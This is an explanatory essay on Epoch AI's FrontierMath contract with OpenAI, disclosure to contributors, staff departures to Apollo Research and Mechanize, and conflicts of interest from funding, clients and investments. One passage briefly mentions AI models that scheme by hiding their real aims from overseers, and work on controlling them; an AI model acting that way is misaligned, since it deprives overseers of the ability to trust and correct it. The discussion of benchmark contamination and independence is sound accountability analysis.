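Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was preparing for independent tests. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

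Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI in public, but the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu's first reply on LessWrong seemed to contradict this, because he wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money. Both statements can be true if Epoch AI could say "an AI company" but not "OpenAI". Besiroglu said that some mathematicians had heard that a laboratory was paying, but not which one. Sevilla later wrote that Epoch AI had told only those who explicitly asked.

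Besiroglu's account of the safeguards also needed correcting. He said that Epoch AI had a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, which allowed independent checks. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, explained that the team was still developing the set. According to the later statement, OpenAI would receive its questions but not the solutions. Glazer believed that o3's score was genuine, but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

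The most serious objection was that having a difficult test could help OpenAI improve its models, even without cheating. A developer can run such a test on many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. This is far more useful for research than one score for each finished model. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous capabilities, and might have refused to help OpenAI improve its models. Others may have accepted lower pay because they thought the work was for a charity.

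Some readers suspected that Epoch AI had kept quiet for fear of losing contributors. The contractor thought poor coordination could also explain the silence, since the people recruiting mathematicians may not have been the ones negotiating with OpenAI. Epoch AI lists the contract without a price. One reader estimated a total cost of $400,000 to $2 million from Epoch AI's job advertisements, but assumed about 1,000 problems, more than three times as many as OpenAI ordered.

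OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several readers urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it and developers often train on test data without noticing.

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. He said it had downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. The timing makes this plausible, since one commenter said work on the problems had begun only around September 2024, but McAleese's statement doesn't cover later models.

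The set of 50 allows a partial check. If OpenAI's models did much better on problems the company had solutions to than on equally hard ones it didn't, that would suggest that answers had leaked into training. Similar results on both would count against a leak, but would not show whether OpenAI had used the scores to steer its research, which only its development records could show.

Epoch AI admitted that it had failed to inform contributors. Besiroglu wrote that openness with the mathematicians should have been a non-negotiable part of the agreement. In its January statement, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. During the dispute, an employee offered only a "best guess" that a planned computer-use benchmark would stay private.

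Under firmer rules from June 2025, Epoch AI would keep ownership of future benchmarks and would not release one without naming its funders. It would also give AI companies equal access, for example by publishing a benchmark or letting any company pay to use it.

These rules did not undo the existing contracts. OpenAI had also commissioned the harder Tier 4, and Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores. Epoch AI's newer tests largely avoid this difficulty because they use unsolved problems, which had no solutions to leak when the tests began.

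Some mathematicians wanted a more radical change. The Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among users of the proof language Lean, includes a proposal for open benchmarks without confidentiality or non-compete clauses. The writer added that the lack of money in this "would be the point".

### Staff who left for Apollo Research and Mechanize

Two of Epoch AI's founders later started organisations with very different aims. Marius Hobbhahn left to create Apollo Research, which works on AI governance and on testing and controlling models that might scheme, that is, hide their real aims from the people overseeing them. In April 2025 Besiroglu announced the start-up Mechanize with Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, his co-author on the study of image classifiers.

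Mechanize planned to build benchmarks, training data and simulated workplaces in which AI systems could learn jobs by trial and reward. Its stated goal was to achieve "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. The founders estimated the potential market from the world's wages, around $60 trillion a year. They expected automation to bring explosive growth and much higher living standards. The company's investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot.

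Zvi's *You Better Mechanize* collected reactions from people worried about AI. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, respected the earlier work of Mechanize's founders but expected their new project to be a huge loss for most people and to contribute to AI development running out of control. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it jarring that people who had built tests of AI as a public good were now using that work to speed AI up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was more positive, because he preferred AI for specific tasks to general superintelligence. Ngo replied that the long tasks Mechanize wanted its systems to handle, which lacked clear criteria for success, were not specialised at all.

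Some people who had thought of Epoch AI as a safety project felt misled. One forum writer complained that donors had paid for staff who then went to work on making AI more capable. Another noted that in February 2023 Epoch AI had sought funding to last until September 2025. This writer argued that if Epoch AI's views had since changed, it might have a duty to return unspent money or pass it on to other projects, but conceded that donors might have received the forecasts and information they paid for.

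How justified this complaint is depends on what Epoch AI had led people to expect. Zvi calls it an AI safety organisation, while Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, calls it an AI governance institution. In its founding announcement, Epoch AI offered to inform AI strategy and did not promise to slow AI down. But Open Philanthropy had classed its first grant to Epoch AI as work on AI risk, and Epoch AI had looked for money and staff on the Effective Altruism Forum. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also pointed out that Sevilla had written three months earlier that he took AI risks seriously.

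Besiroglu denied that Mechanize's founders had belonged to the safety community. Ngo still thought they had benefited from it enough for his criticism to stand. Tao Lin, who had talked to all three founders over several years, did not feel betrayed. He said that they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster progress.

Barnett wrote that he had never taken money meant for slowing AI down and used it to speed AI up. He said Mechanize had its own funding and did not plan to meaningfully use benchmarks, data or tools from the founders' previous jobs. One critic objected that "meaningfully" left a lot of room for interpretation. Barnett answered that nobody had produced evidence of wrongdoing, and that a past grant to an employer could not oblige its staff to share the funder's views forever. Another critic suggested that a time-limited obligation would be easier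 to defend.

A disagreement about timing underlay the quarrel about loyalty. In a podcast interview, Besiroglu and Erdil said they did not expect AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045. Zvi accepts that automating ordinary jobs sooner could make sense if superintelligence is that far away. But he argues that if it is close, the same work makes it arrive sooner and leaves less time to prepare.

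Sevilla said he was staying at Epoch AI and had become more sceptical about AI risk as he learned more. He put the chance that AI would turn out badly for humans overall at 15 per cent, and worried more about concentrated power and a gradual loss of human influence than about a violent takeover. On balance he supported faster development, partly because the benefits might come in time to help his older relatives. He would not personally accept a hundred-year delay to cut the risk from 15 per cent to 1 per cent, though he did not think anyone faced such a choice. Critics who value future generations as much as people alive today would accept the delay.

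He stressed that these were his own views and that his colleagues held a range of views. He noted that *AI 2027*, whose perspective he did not share, relied heavily on Epoch AI's work. In his June essay he wrote that Epoch AI did not exist to incubate companies, but that it was natural for staff with different beliefs to leave for different projects. He added that Epoch AI might negotiate a fair price if former staff wanted to make money from work they had done there.

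Having former staff on both sides is consistent with neutrality, but their effects do not necessarily cancel out. It would be evidence of harm if a leading developer made clear gains with Mechanize's simulations that it could not have made with a competitor's, or if Mechanize were shown to have built them with Epoch AI's tools. One forum participant thought a large effect was unlikely because many companies were already trying to automate work and most start-ups with such ambitions fail. Even if the effect were small, donors would have helped build the founders' skills and reputations, and a licence fee could not return that contribution.

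### Funders, clients and shares

Coefficient Giving has provided about 95 per cent of the donations that Epoch AI lists, so losing its support would probably force deep cuts. A funder in that position can influence research without giving instructions, because staff can guess which results it would welcome.

The published record gives some evidence that Epoch AI was independent of its funder, Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated much faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had assumed in the model she built at Open Philanthropy, which gave Epoch AI a larger grant four months later. Open Philanthropy also continued its support after Sevilla publicly favoured faster AI development. Evidence that the funding had harmed Epoch AI's independence would be a study it shelved, or a conclusion it softened, because Open Philanthropy disliked it.

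Epoch AI's contracts create a more direct conflict of interest, because it tests models from companies that also hire it and could stop doing so if they disliked the results. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have been clients, although Anthropic's contract was a small pilot for a benchmark in 2024.

Epoch AI promises to disclose any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and editorial independence is one of its criteria for accepting work. Its client list shows who might have influence but omits prices, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the budget comes from any one company.

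Readers can compare Epoch AI's scores for its clients' models with those of other testers. If Epoch AI's scores were consistently higher, that would be a warning sign. The known mistakes do not show this pattern, since the faulty grading program found in January 2026 had rejected correct answers from OpenAI's models. That year, OpenAI also paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data. Correcting faulty problems can help any strong model, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in higher scores.

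Epoch AI does not lobby or recommend policies, though it may point out a policy's consequences. For example, it might estimate how many developers a law based on training compute would cover, and note that keeping the number small means raising the threshold, without saying whether the number should be small. Its choice of questions can still help one side, because estimating how many companies a law would burden draws attention to the law's costs. A fair test of its neutrality would be whether it studies the benefits of regulation as readily as the costs.

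Epoch AI invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. The reasoning is that if AI advances quickly, these shares should rise, giving it more to spend when its work matters most. But the investment gives Epoch AI a financial interest in the industry it measures, since optimistic findings could raise the value of its shares.

Epoch AI's early errors do not suggest a bias towards optimism. The large-scale trend of 2022 greatly underestimated GPT-4's compute, and the first projection of when developers would run out of text was too pessimistic. It is unclear whether Epoch AI owned such shares at the time, and its funding page does not say how much it has invested or in which companies. To rule out a conflict of interest, outsiders would need those details and would need to know whether Epoch AI trades before publishing results that could move prices.
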